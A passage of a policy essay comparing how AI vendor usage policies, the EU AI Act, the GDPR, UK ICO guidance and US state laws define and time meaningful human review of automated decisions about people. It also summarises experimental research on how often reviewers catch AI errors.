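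One boundary is between information and advice. If a tenant asks a housing charity's chatbot about eviction, it can explain how much notice the law requires, since that is general information. If it tells her that her own landlord's notice is invalid and she can stay, it is advising her on her legal rights, and a qualified person must review the answer before she receives it. But people rarely ask general questions. Once the tenant has typed in the date on her notice, a helpful answer will use it. An exclusion for explaining a diagnosis that a clinician has already given has the same problem, because the patient may next ask whether to stop taking the tablets. OpenAI requires a licensed professional to be involved in tailored advice that needs a licence. Google's clause applies only to automated decisions, so it doesn't cover advice.

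Ranking someone low can have the same effect as rejecting them if recruiters never reach their application, so Anthropic puts screening, ranking, advancing and rejecting candidates under the same requirement. The Commission's draft similarly gives the example of a tool that scores candidates for recruiters who can override it. The Commission treats this tool as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the recruiters' decision. On that view, Workday's argument that its customers make the hiring decisions would not keep a ranking tool off the EU list.

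Summaries are harder to classify. Anthropic's requirement excludes internal drafting, research, summarisation and analysis that is "not the ultimate High-risk AI Recommendation delivered". This is sensible when a model tidies up a caseworker's notes. But if a model condenses a 200-page medical file for an insurer's doctor and leaves out a specialist's letter, the doctor would make the recommendation without knowing the letter exists. A customer could also avoid the requirement by calling a recommendation "analysis" and having an employee copy it into the decision.

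The Commission's draft test depends less on which output comes last. It treats a task as preparatory if the output is general background, such as references to the relevant law, but not if the system evaluates the particular case. For example, software may scan visa applications and file them in fixed folders, but it loses the exemption if it labels documents as more or less useful. A vendor also can't gain the exemption by splitting one high-risk system into several harmless-looking parts, because the Commission would assess them together. This test is better at catching disguised recommendations, but it leaves some doubt about a summary that contains only facts, since someone or something has to choose which facts to include.

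Anthropic's last boundary is between judgment and the application of a fixed rule. A customer does not need human review when the model carries out a decision that a person has already made, for example by sending a rejection letter, or when it applies a fixed rule, formula or algorithm and "exercises no judgment about the individual". Rejecting every applicant for a driving job who has no driving licence would therefore not need review, but rejecting everyone with less than five years of *relevant* experience probably would, because the model has to judge what is relevant.

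A fixed rule can still do great harm. Robodebt did, partly because its averaging formula involved no judgment about any individual. A language model doing the same arithmetic could have fallen within this exclusion, although Anthropic's separate ban on illegal uses would still have applied. The exclusion works only if someone competent has checked the rule, including what happens to people whose circumstances it does not fit. The EU AI Act has a similar gap. *Five Steps for Amended EU AI Act Compliance*, by Neto Galvão and Le Quellenec, explains that a spreadsheet that filters candidates by years of experience is not AI under the Act, while a tool that learns from past hiring decisions to rank them is. California's definition is wider and includes any technology that uses personal information and computation to replace a human decision.

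### The exception for favourable decisions

Where the law permits, Anthropic also lets customers act without human review on a recommendation that is "wholly favorable" to the individual, in four cases:

- paying an insurance claim
- approving coverage or prior authorisation for care that a clinician has ordered
- granting eligibility for a healthcare service or programme
- granting or continuing a public benefit or service

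A partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions still needs human review. Suppose a storm damages a roof and the owner claims $10,000. If the model recommends paying all of it, the insurer can pay immediately. If it recommends $6,000, a qualified person has to review the recommendation, because the insurer would be refusing the other $4,000. Otherwise, an insurer could avoid review by paying $100 on every claim it wanted to reject. The requirement also applies to disputes such as the one over UnitedHealth's nH Predict, because approving 10 days of care when the doctor has ordered 30 is a partial approval.

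Anthropic gives no reason for the exception, but there is a good case for it. If an insurer wrongly refuses a claim, the patient may go without treatment and has to discover the mistake and appeal. When an insurer wrongly pays, it bears the first loss itself and has the records and the motive to look for the error. Paying without review also gets money to people sooner and leaves reviewers more time for the refusals. If a model would pay 800 of an insurer's 1,000 daily claims in full, two reviewers working eight hours each would have less than a minute per claim to check all 1,000, but almost five minutes per claim to check only the other 200.

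Google's wording has a similar effect, since a decision wholly in someone's favour has no "detrimental" impact on them. But it has this effect in every area, including loans and job offers, whereas Anthropic's exception covers only the four cases.

One objection is that a wrongful approval can hurt the person who receives it. If an agency pays a family a benefit by mistake, the family may spend the money and later have to repay it. Annex III lists systems for granting or reclaiming public benefits as high-risk. A wrongful approval can also hurt other people. If a treatment programme has 50 places and the model admits someone who is not eligible, an eligible patient may be left without one. This may be why Anthropic did not extend the exception to hiring, university admissions or tenancies, where accepting one applicant often means refusing another. The exception does not cover loan approvals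 either, and a borrower who cannot afford the repayments may end up worse off.

The other main objection concerns unequal treatment of groups. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 valid claims. The model pays 900 of the first group's claims at once but only 700 of the second's, and sends the rest to reviewers, who approve 90 percent of them. The first group has 100 delayed claims and 10 wrongful refusals, while the second has 300 delayed claims and 30 wrongful refusals. Every automatic payment is correct, and the reviewers treat both groups alike. They cannot detect the disparity from their own files because they never see the claims the model paid. The Commission recognises this kind of harm in its draft guidelines, which mention people whom a benefits system singles out for further inspection or gives lower priority.

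These objections don't justify having a person approve every payment. An insurer can check a sample of payments for wrongful ones, and can look for unequal treatment by comparing how often the model approves claims from different groups. Anthropic's exception requires neither check, though its general ban on discriminatory practices still applies. Sampling helps less when a programme has few places, because an eligible patient may have lost her place by the time anyone finds the mistake. For such programmes, review before admission seems worth the delay, even though Anthropic does not ask for it.

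### Five uses at one employer

Suppose a retail chain uses the same language model to draft job adverts, summarise CVs, rank candidates, reject candidates and set shifts. The table shows how the wording of each list applies to these uses. The EU entries are for a system that the vendor sells for all five uses, because EU classification depends on the purpose the vendor intends. If the chain instead chose to use a general-purpose chatbot for a high-risk purpose, Article 25 of the AI Act could make the chain the provider, with a provider's duties.

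| List | Drafting adverts | Summarising CVs | Ranking candidates | Rejecting candidates | Setting shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | No, unless the summary amounts to screening | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | No | Probably not | Probably | Yes | If the effect is material |
| Google | No | No | Unclear | Yes | If it materially harms the worker |
| Microsoft | No | Probably not | Probably | Yes | Rarely |
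| EU AI Act, Annex III | If the model sets the requirements | If the summary assesses the candidate | Yes | Yes | If it uses behaviour or personal traits, or significantly changes regular hours |
| California | No | Probably not | If it substantially replaces a human decision | If no person is properly involved | If no person is properly involved |

All six lists cover a model that rejects job candidates by itself. In California, though, the employer may not have to offer an opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess candidates' ability to do the job and the tool works as intended without unlawful discrimination.

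Only the EU's list covers job adverts, because the others mostly concern effects on a particular person, and nobody has applied when the advert is written. If a recruiter supplies the tasks and qualifications and the model writes them up, the Commission would exempt the system as performing a narrow procedural task. If the model works out the necessary qualifications from a brief description of the post, the system is high-risk, because those requirements affect who can get the job. A model trained on past recruitment might, for example, include a degree requirement that the work does not justify.

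The Commission would exempt a tool that organises CV information into a database for recruiters to search, but it would treat a tool that profiles each candidate's competence as high-risk if the profile affects the shortlist. Anthropic's exclusion for internal summaries is broader, though a summary that ends with "not suitable for interview" is hard to distinguish from screening.

OpenAI's policies separately forbid evaluating or classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, even with human review. Ranking candidates for a sales assistant job by how agreeable they seem would probably breach this ban, even if a recruiter checked the results. OpenAI probably doesn't mean the ban to cover almost every assessment of a candidate, since it would then have little reason to list employment among the areas where it requires human review.

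The lists disagree most about work shifts. Anthropic names shifts explicitly, with no exception for small changes or for extra hours a worker wanted. Google's policy covers only changes that are materially harmful. As an example of a high-risk system, the Commission describes a scheduler that ranks workers by punctuality, customer ratings and how often they decline shifts, then gives the lowest-ranked workers fewer hours. A system that assigns work by availability or a forklift permit would generally not be high-risk.

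A chain that used Anthropic's model could have managers review each rota, or it could have them write a fixed rule, such as offering Sunday shifts in order of seniority, and use the model only to apply it. The rule would take less of the managers' time, but a worker with a bad rota would need someone willing to reconsider it.

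## Setting the standard for the reviewer and the timing of review

A manager who reconsiders a rota may know the shop, the worker and the reason for the complaint, or may have only the model's output and an "approve" button. Legislators, regulators and vendors try to distinguish between these two kinds of human review by setting a standard for the reviewer, but they disagree about when the review has to happen.

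### The parts of the standard

A reviewer needs competence, information, time and the authority to reach a different result. The reviewer also needs to be independent of the software's output, because someone with all four may still look only for reasons to agree with it. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a credit score below 600, its software gives a nurse a score of 540, and a loan officer reviews the refusal.

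The officer has to understand lending, what the score predicts and when it tends to be wrong. California's rules emphasise knowledge of the tool. According to Kegler Brown, a US law firm, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output. Anthropic emphasises knowledge of the subject and asks for someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output "in that field", plus a licence if the law requires one for the work. A doctor who has never learned how a care-prediction tool works might therefore satisfy Anthropic but not California. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets a higher bar for knowledge of the tool. Under its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), reviewers should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations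 and risks.

If the officer sees only the number 540, she can disagree with it only by guessing. She needs the payment records behind it and any relevant facts the software did not use. California requires the reviewer to analyse the output together with any other information relevant to the decision. In their 2018 guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection authorities similarly expected the reviewer to consider all the relevant data. The bank may not have all of this information, because a company that sells scores can keep its method secret. Article 13 of the AI Act will require vendors of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use, but these describe the system in general and may not explain why this nurse scored 540.

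None of these tests sets a minimum time. Cigna's doctors were licensed, could approve a claim and could have opened the patient's file, yet by ProPublica's account they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial. A regulator could object under the ICO's draft, since nobody can take the relevant data into account in 1.2 seconds. But the regulator would have to find out how long the reviews took, and it probably couldn't learn that from the customer's written policy.

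A reviewer's authority depends on what happens to them when they use it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) records that the ICO wanted reviewers to be free to override the system and confident that they would not be penalised for it. A bank can undermine that confidence without changing anyone's formal powers. If loan officers must write a justification only when they overrule a refusal, and lose part of their bonus when such a borrower defaults, their safest course is to agree with the system.

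These tests cover independence least. In Detroit, the security contractor's identification of Robert Williams rested on the face match it was supposed to check. Similarly, an officer who starts from a score of 540 may treat an old missed payment as confirmation, though she would have thought little of it without the score. Article 14 of the AI Act goes furthest on independence. It requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. A customer using remote biometric identification generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. Even two people are not fully independent if both have only the same pair of similar faces to look at.

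If the software is right about 97 refusals in 100, a careful officer will agree with nearly all of them, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that a reviewer lacks independence. In 2019 the ICO therefore said that when reviewers routinely agree with the system and also cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count in law as solely automated.

### How the tests compare

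| Test | Competence | Information | Time | Authority | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's rules | To interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | Not mentioned | To make or change the decision | Not mentioned |
| UK, ICO draft | Training and qualifications to understand the system | The data and factors behind the decision | No minimum, but before the decision takes effect | To alter the decision, with discretion | Only that the reviewer has real influence |
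| GDPR Article 22 guidelines | To change the decision | All the relevant data | Not mentioned | To change the decision | Only that the reviewer has real influence |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence and training | The system's capacities and limitations | Not mentioned, but the customer must provide "necessary support" | To disregard, override or reverse the output | Awareness of automation bias, and two people for biometric identification |
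| Anthropic's policy | Training or experience in the field, and any licence the law requires | Not specified | Not mentioned | To change the recommendation | Not mentioned |

The tests also have different legal effects. A customer that passes California's test leaves the state's rules on automated decisions altogether. The California Privacy Protection Agency declined to narrow its definition of the technology covered, or to add the term AI to it, in its replies to public comments in *FSOR Appendix B*. In the UK, and under Article 22 in the EU, meaningful involvement means that the decision is no longer solely automated, so the special rules for such decisions no longer apply. Customers therefore have a reason to overstate their reviews. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, the ICO found in a report on recruitment that many employers called their tools decision support when often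 nobody was meaningfully involved.

The AI Act makes human oversight mandatory and divides the duty between vendor and customer. Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that people can understand its limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the customer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Apart from the rule on biometric identification, Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each output. A customer might comply by having a person watch the system and intervene when necessary, if that is proportionate to the risk.

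British law has the most explicit test. Since 5 February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Under the ICO's draft, the reviewer should apply the criteria to every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. The review must come before the customer applies the decision, while someone can still change it. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement. The customer should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

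In the ICO's example of sufficient human involvement, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding whether to issue a warning. In its example of insufficient involvement, a bank's software profiles customers and raises credit limits in real time, and no person looks at a case unless the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO classifies the two cases by what a person can do before the decision takes effect, even though the manager may approve warnings without scrutiny and the bank's software may be excellent.

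Under both the general UK rules and the parallel rules for the police, anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. The ICO explains that reviewers can find a complex profile difficult to explain or challenge. Under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a provision of the Data Protection Act as amended in 2025, a police decision is "significant" only if its effect is adverse. Under the general UK rule, an automated decision to grant a benefit can also be significant. The police rule makes a distinction like Anthropic's exception for favourable decisions, but applies it more widely.

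Under Anthropic's clause, the qualified person also "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of what the customer delivers or decides. That is reasonable for a tax adviser who runs her own practice and sets her own hours. But the clause makes an employee who must clear hundreds of cases a day just as responsible, and it doesn't explicitly require her employer to give her the time or the records to do the job. Requiring her to review "meaningfully" implies both, but a customer trying to save money could interpret the word loosely. This comes close to Elish's moral crumple zone. A better clause would make the customer responsible for the working conditions and the reviewer responsible for the judgment.

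### When the vendor's score is itself the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, defended its scores much as Workday defends its hiring tools, by arguing that its clients make the actual decisions. The EU's Court of Justice considered this argument in case C-634/21.

A lender had refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and to remove entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which factors it had used or how much weight it gave them. When Hesse's data protection authority declined to intervene, OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could be an automated decision in its own right.

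In the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the judges began from the wording of Article 22. It applies only if there is a decision, if that decision rests solely on automated processing, and if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. They reasoned as follows:

1. The GDPR does not define "decision", but the recitals (explanatory notes at the start of the law) include measures that significantly affect someone. The word is therefore broad enough to cover the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness.
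2. SCHUFA's software produced the score from personal data in order to predict behaviour. This is profiling, and everyone accepted that it was automated.
3. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The score thus affected the applicant significantly, even though the bank issued the refusal.

It followed that where a score "plays a determining role" in granting credit, the agency that establishes it is already making an automated decision.

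In support of this reading, the Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its scoring. The bank would have to explain the score but generally could not, because it did not have the information. OQ would therefore be unable to get the explanation she was entitled to. This accountability gap can arise when a customer makes the decision but the vendor has the information needed to explain it. The Court closed it by placing duties on the vendor.

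Lawyers quickly saw that the judgment mattered for vendors. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, pointed out that the credit agency, as well as the lender, must now comply with Article 22. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* interprets the judgment as extending Article 22 to service providers that generate a score. Such a vendor can make an automated decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person gives explicit consent. A scoring company usually has no contract with the applicant, so to rely on the first ground it would have to argue that its score is necessary for the lender's contract.

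SCHUFA's best hope of a legal ground was authorisation by German law. The Wiesbaden court doubted that the German statute provided this, because it regulates the use of scores and does not mention producing them. The CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), a press release on the judgment, confirms that the Court left that question to the Wiesbaden court, so the ruling did not establish that SCHUFA had acted unlawfully. Even where a ground exists, the person has safeguards. If the ground is contract or consent, these include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. The vendor would need staff who can reconsider a score, and it would owe the applicant meaningful information about the logic involved.

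A vendor's legal position can thus depend on how its customers behave. A score is probably a decision if the bank using it refuses nearly everyone who scores low, but the same score may be only advice at a bank whose officers examine the applications and lend to many low scorers. The Court set no percentage, so a vendor whose customers follow its scores in 70 percent of cases cannot be sure whether those scores count as decisions. A vendor also cannot safely avoid finding out how often customers follow its scores, because the test concerns the effect of the score and not what the vendor knew. A vendor relying on Workday's defence might prefer to have no records of how closely customers follow its tools, but a vendor in SCHUFA's position needs them.

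The judgment does not apply to every vendor. SCHUFA was a *controller*, the GDPR's term for an organisation that determines why and how it uses personal data. It kept its own records on consumers and sold scores to many lenders. A software company that scores applicants only on an employer's instructions, using the employer's data, would normally be a *processor*, and Article 22 mainly binds controllers. A vendor that pools data across its customers or itself decides what the scores should measure would find it harder to claim that it is a processor.

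### Tracking and tracing

These legal tests examine the person who reviews a case. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask instead whether the whole arrangement of people and machines is under human control. Their account grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons and adapts philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that people control their actions when the actions come from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two conditions.

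The *tracking* condition is that the system's behaviour responds to relevant changes in human moral reasons and in the facts of the situation. The *tracing* condition is that someone can trace an outcome to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must be able to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects.

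The refusal of the nurse's loan can fail either condition. Suppose her score is low because she missed two payments during a hospital stay three years ago, and she has paid on time ever since. The bank's legitimate reason for refusing a loan is that the borrower is unlikely to repay. If the bank would consider a past illness irrelevant to that, but the software scores her the same as someone who simply stopped paying, the refusal doesn't track the bank's reasons. A refusal based on another customer's records would also fail, because it responds to the wrong facts. The software and a loan officer can share the tracking. If the officer reads the hospital letter and approves the loan, the combined system responds to the reason that the software didn't account for.

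Tracing fails if knowledge is too scattered. The officer who signed the refusal may not know how the score works. The manager who set the threshold at 600 may know how many defaults to expect below it, but not which people it treats unfairly. The vendor's analyst understands the score but doesn't know about the bank's threshold. None of them may be able to understand the refusal and answer for it. The bank could fix this by making its head of lending responsible for the refusals and giving her access to the vendor's evidence and the bank's results. She would have struggled to get the vendor's evidence under SCHUFA's policy of secrecy.

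Tracking and tracing can each hold without the other. Robodebt's senior officials could have understood the averaging formula and its effects, so tracing was possible. But tracking failed because the formula did not respond to whether a person had earned the income. Conversely, a very accurate model might respond to the right reasons in nearly every case even though nobody at the bank or the vendor could explain what it did or answer for it.

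This account is a reply to Matthias's responsibility gap, the idea that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to deserve blame for its actions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would make a traceable person a condition of using the machine, so an organisation that cannot find one should not deploy it. The lift in Matthias's example would be no more predictable, but someone would have to know in advance that it might strand people and accept responsibility for running it anyway.

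Neither tracking nor tracing requires a person to approve each decision. A designer could satisfy tracing, and software that handles the facts well could satisfy tracking by itself. A reviewer who clicks "approve" without understanding the case helps satisfy neither. The ICO's draft, by contrast, does not count design as human involvement. The two approaches complement each other, because good design prevents the same mistake in thousands of cases, while a reviewer can catch circumstances the designer did not anticipate, such as a hospital stay.

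The theory is hard to use as a compliance test because the parties may disagree about which reasons are relevant. A bank might refuse small loans because they make little profit, and a system that did this consistently would track the bank's commercial reasons. The nurse could object that the bank's profit has nothing to do with whether she can repay. To settle the dispute, someone must first decide whose reasons the system ought to track, which is partly a legal and political question. The theory also sets no threshold for how well a system must track those reasons, so a vendor could not use it to tell a customer whether its reviewers are good enough.

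### Review before, during or after the decision

Review before a decision takes effect protects people from harm that they may never discover or be able to undo. It takes staff time on every case, including those where the software was right, and delays the outcome. Intervention during operation suits systems that act continuously and that someone can stop safely. Appeal afterwards takes staff time only when someone objects, but the affected person bears the harm in the meantime and has to do the work of objecting.

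Suppose the bank refuses 1,000 loans a month and 100 of the refusals are wrong. An officer takes 20 minutes to review a refusal properly and catches every error in the cases she reviews. Reviewing all the refusals before they go out takes about 333 hours and corrects all 100 errors. If the bank reviews only appeals, and 100 people appeal, including 30 of those it wrongly refused, the work takes about 33 hours but leaves 70 wrongful refusals in place. Reviewing appeals corrects more errors per hour of staff time because people who know that something is wrong tend to come forward. But far fewer people might appeal. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case allege that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders do, which would mean two people out of 1,000.

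Appeals can also bring in facts that an earlier reviewer lacked. The nurse's hospital letter was not in the bank's file, so a conscientious officer could have reviewed the refusal beforehand and upheld it. Appeals are therefore still needed even after a careful prior review.

#### The UK's right of challenge

For most data, Parliament has moved the UK from human review before a decision towards appeal afterwards. Under the old rule, a customer could not make a significant decision by software alone unless an exception applied. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO describes this as a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A customer may now rely on its legitimate interests, a legal ground that requires it to weigh those interests against the person's. It may not rely on recognised legitimate interests, the UK's list of pre-approved public-interest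 purposes. Tighter limits remain for special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

A customer that automates a significant decision must give the person affected information about it, let her make representations, provide human intervention if she asks for it, and let her contest the result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explains these four safeguards in detail. For a loan decision, the information might include the data used, the period it covered and the risk factors the system identified. The customer must respond to a request within one month, or up to three if the request is complex or the person has made several.

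The ICO distinguishes *human involvement*, which happens while the customer is making the decision, from *human intervention*, which happens afterwards at the request of the person affected. The standard for the later reviewer is much the same, but she should consider new evidence from that person as well as the data the system used. The ICO also advises customers to monitor the results, because the system may have a fault if reviewers regularly change challenged decisions. A lack of successful appeals is weaker evidence that the system works, since people may have given up or never learned that they could appeal.

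A British bank can therefore either pay for a meaningful review of every refusal and stay outside these rules, or automate the refusals and pay for notices and appeals. If few people appeal, automation will usually be cheaper.

The EU keeps the prohibition, and the CJEU held in the SCHUFA case that it applies even if the affected person never invokes it. In practice, the EU and UK rules differ less than they appear to, because a European bank with a valid exception may also automate its decisions and offer human intervention later. The UK has mainly widened the circumstances in which a vendor's customer may do this.

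In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for violating the European prohibition by automatically deactivating drivers' accounts when the company suspected fraud or when customer ratings were too low. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were inactive, and persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. Biçer (2026), in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*, reports that Uber "fundamentally disagree[s]" and considers the fine disproportionate. The company says people are now involved in these decisions and drivers can challenge them. Uber has appealed, so a court may reduce or cancel the fine.

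Uber's process would not necessarily have been lawful under the UK's more permissive rules. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) notes that a company relying on legitimate interests would still have to inform drivers and offer a human review. But even a prompt appeal would have left a driver without income from Uber for days or weeks. If Uber suspected a driver of taking unnecessary detours, it could have let him keep working while someone checked the route. After a credible report of violence, however, passengers' safety could justify suspending the driver at once and reviewing the case within hours.

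#### Colorado's review on request

Colorado's SB 26-189 also relies mainly on review after the decision. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a customer must describe the technology's role in plain language within 30 days of an adverse outcome. The affected person can then ask the customer to correct factual errors in the data and can request meaningful human review and reconsideration. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* adds that these rights apply when the technology "materially influenced" the decision and that customers must keep records for at least three years.

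Under Colorado's wording, which is stricter than California's, a customer that has a human make the decision could still owe the affected person a review if the software materially influenced the result. However, the definition in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review.

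The Colorado right has two weaknesses. Customers have to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so one with thin margins or many refusals may argue that it cannot afford to. Review may also come too late when the thing refused is scarce. A rejected tenant who learns about the software 30 days later may get the decision overturned after someone else has moved into the flat. The attorney general enforces the law, and CITI Program, a training provider, notes that it creates no new right for individuals to sue.

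California also uses appeals, and lets a business avoid some of its duties to consumers by appointing a human to review contested decisions. Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* explains that this reviewer must be able to analyse the output, know how to interpret it and have the authority to change the decision. California requires nearly the same of a reviewer who acts before a decision is made.

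For dismissals, though, California chose to protect workers before they are dismissed. In September 2026 it adopted a law against firing people on the basis of AI alone. Dismissal should be treated differently from, say, a refused credit card because the worker's pay stops, health insurance often depends on the job, and the employer may fill the post before any appeal ends. A manager who has to decide before the dismissal can prevent these losses if she does more than endorse the system's recommendation.

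#### Stopping equipment while it runs

A person cannot approve every movement of a warehouse robot. Anthropic therefore has a separate rule for models that control hardware that could cause serious harm, when no person approves each action. It covers vehicles, machinery that could crush someone, hazardous materials, devices that deliver drugs to the body, safety systems and industrial processes. A qualified person must be able to observe the equipment and stop it at any time. If that person intervenes, or if the connection to Anthropic's services fails, the equipment must stop or stay in a safe state.

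In addition to an observer, Anthropic requires the equipment or a separate controller to enforce limits on variables such as speed, force, temperature and dose, whatever the model outputs. A robot arm moving at two metres a second travels a metre in the half-second a person may need to react, so someone could press the stop button too late. A speed limit outside the model's control works even if the observer is distracted, as the safety driver in the Uber test car was. The rule does not apply when a qualified person checks the commands before the equipment carries them out, so customers can choose prior review instead.

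Decisions about people rarely have an equivalent of the safe state. Pausing a robot arm usually harms nobody, but pausing a benefit while a caseworker investigates may leave a family without food money. Freezing a bank account on suspicion of fraud protects the money but may stop the owner from paying rent. A bank that uses this method needs an analyst who can lift a freeze within hours, and it could let essential payments continue in the meantime.

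#### Choosing the timing

Customers should review an adverse decision before it takes effect when the harm is hard to reverse, when it starts at once, or when the person affected is unlikely to discover an error. Dismissals, evictions and refusals of urgent medical care meet at least one of these conditions, and so do rejections of job applicants, who seldom learn why they failed. An appeal alone may be enough where the person sees the result immediately, can correct it easily and loses little while waiting, as with a refused increase in a credit limit. Even in these cases, an appeal works only if people know that software was involved. Anthropic requires customers to tell them but doesn't require an appeal process, so unless the law provides for one, a person may have no one at the customer to turn to when a reviewer makes a mistake.

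### When the rules apply

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | 25 May 2018 |
| UK test of "no meaningful human involvement" | 5 February 2026 |
| California's rules on automated decisions | 1 January 2027, for businesses already using the technology |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
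| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The postponement affects Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. Until December 2027, European employers that rank candidates with software have no duty under the Act to appoint a competent overseer. But Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to such employers, and the Uber fine concerned events that ended in 2022. A vendor would be giving its European customers bad advice if it told them to wait for the AI Act.

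In the UK, the statutory test is in force, but the ICO has not finalised its interpretation. It published draft guidance on 31 March 2026 and closed the consultation on 29 May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version would follow in the summer. On 13 November, the ICO's online advertising report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed the guidance on AI and automated decision-making as "forthcoming". The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases once it takes effect, which Mondaq does not expect until 2027. This gives customers a reason to build their reviews around the draft criteria now.

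## How often human reviewers catch AI errors

The ICO's draft criteria describe what a reviewer should know, see and be free to do. They contain no figure for how many wrong outputs such a reviewer will catch, and a bank could meet all of them while its loan officers approve most of the software's mistakes. Researchers have tried to measure this by giving people AI suggestions, making some of them wrong or biased, and recording what people do with them. Reviewers can fail in three ways:

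- They accept a wrong output. For example, an officer confirms a refusal that rests on another customer's missed payments.
- They override a right one. An officer who distrusts the software lends to someone who cannot repay.
- They follow the software only when its advice fits a prejudice, which researchers call *selective adherence*. An officer confirms the refusals of foreign applicants but takes a second look at local applicants with the same score.

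### Accepting wrong outputs

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 people in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had actually written the figures by hand, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on similar tables. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

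People caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82 percent of spelling errors, such as a confused digit, and about 77 percent of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of figures that broke a definition in the instructions, although the definitions were at the bottom of every screen. Overall, they judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly, compared with the 57 percent someone would have scored by rejecting all seven without reading them.

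A recruiter with a CV in front of her can see that a model has copied the wrong graduation year. But she has to understand the job to see that the model is wrong about whether an applicant's experience is relevant, and this second kind of error is more likely to keep a good applicant from getting an interview.

Beck and colleagues also studied what made people more or less likely to accept wrong figures, and what happened to the correct ones.

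| Condition | Accepting wrong figures | Rejecting right figures |
|---|---|---|
| Participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one | More often | Less often |
| Participants had a favourable view of AI | More often | Less often |
| Participants spent longer on the task | Less often | More often |
| The most accurate tenth would earn a bonus | No meaningful change | No meaningful change |
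| The AI's first three figures were all wrong | No meaningful change | At most slightly more often |

Conditions that reduced one kind of error tended to increase the other. The researchers correctly warn that requiring people to type in a correction encourages them to accept wrong figures, but the requirement also led them to reject fewer right ones. Accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement than without it (68 versus 66 percent), but a fuller statistical analysis found no difference.

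Scepticism about AI was associated with higher accuracy, but the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways. The researchers had measured attitudes in a survey a week earlier, but more than half the participants had not taken it. Those participants performed much like those with favourable views, so a customer that doesn't select its reviewers should probably expect them to lean towards trusting AI.

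Bias can be harder to spot than an error in a table, which is visible on the screen, because it may show up only across many decisions. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States shortlisted applicants for 16 occupations. In each round they had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four applicants were about equally qualified. Two of them were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth applicant was plainly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control how strongly it favoured one group.

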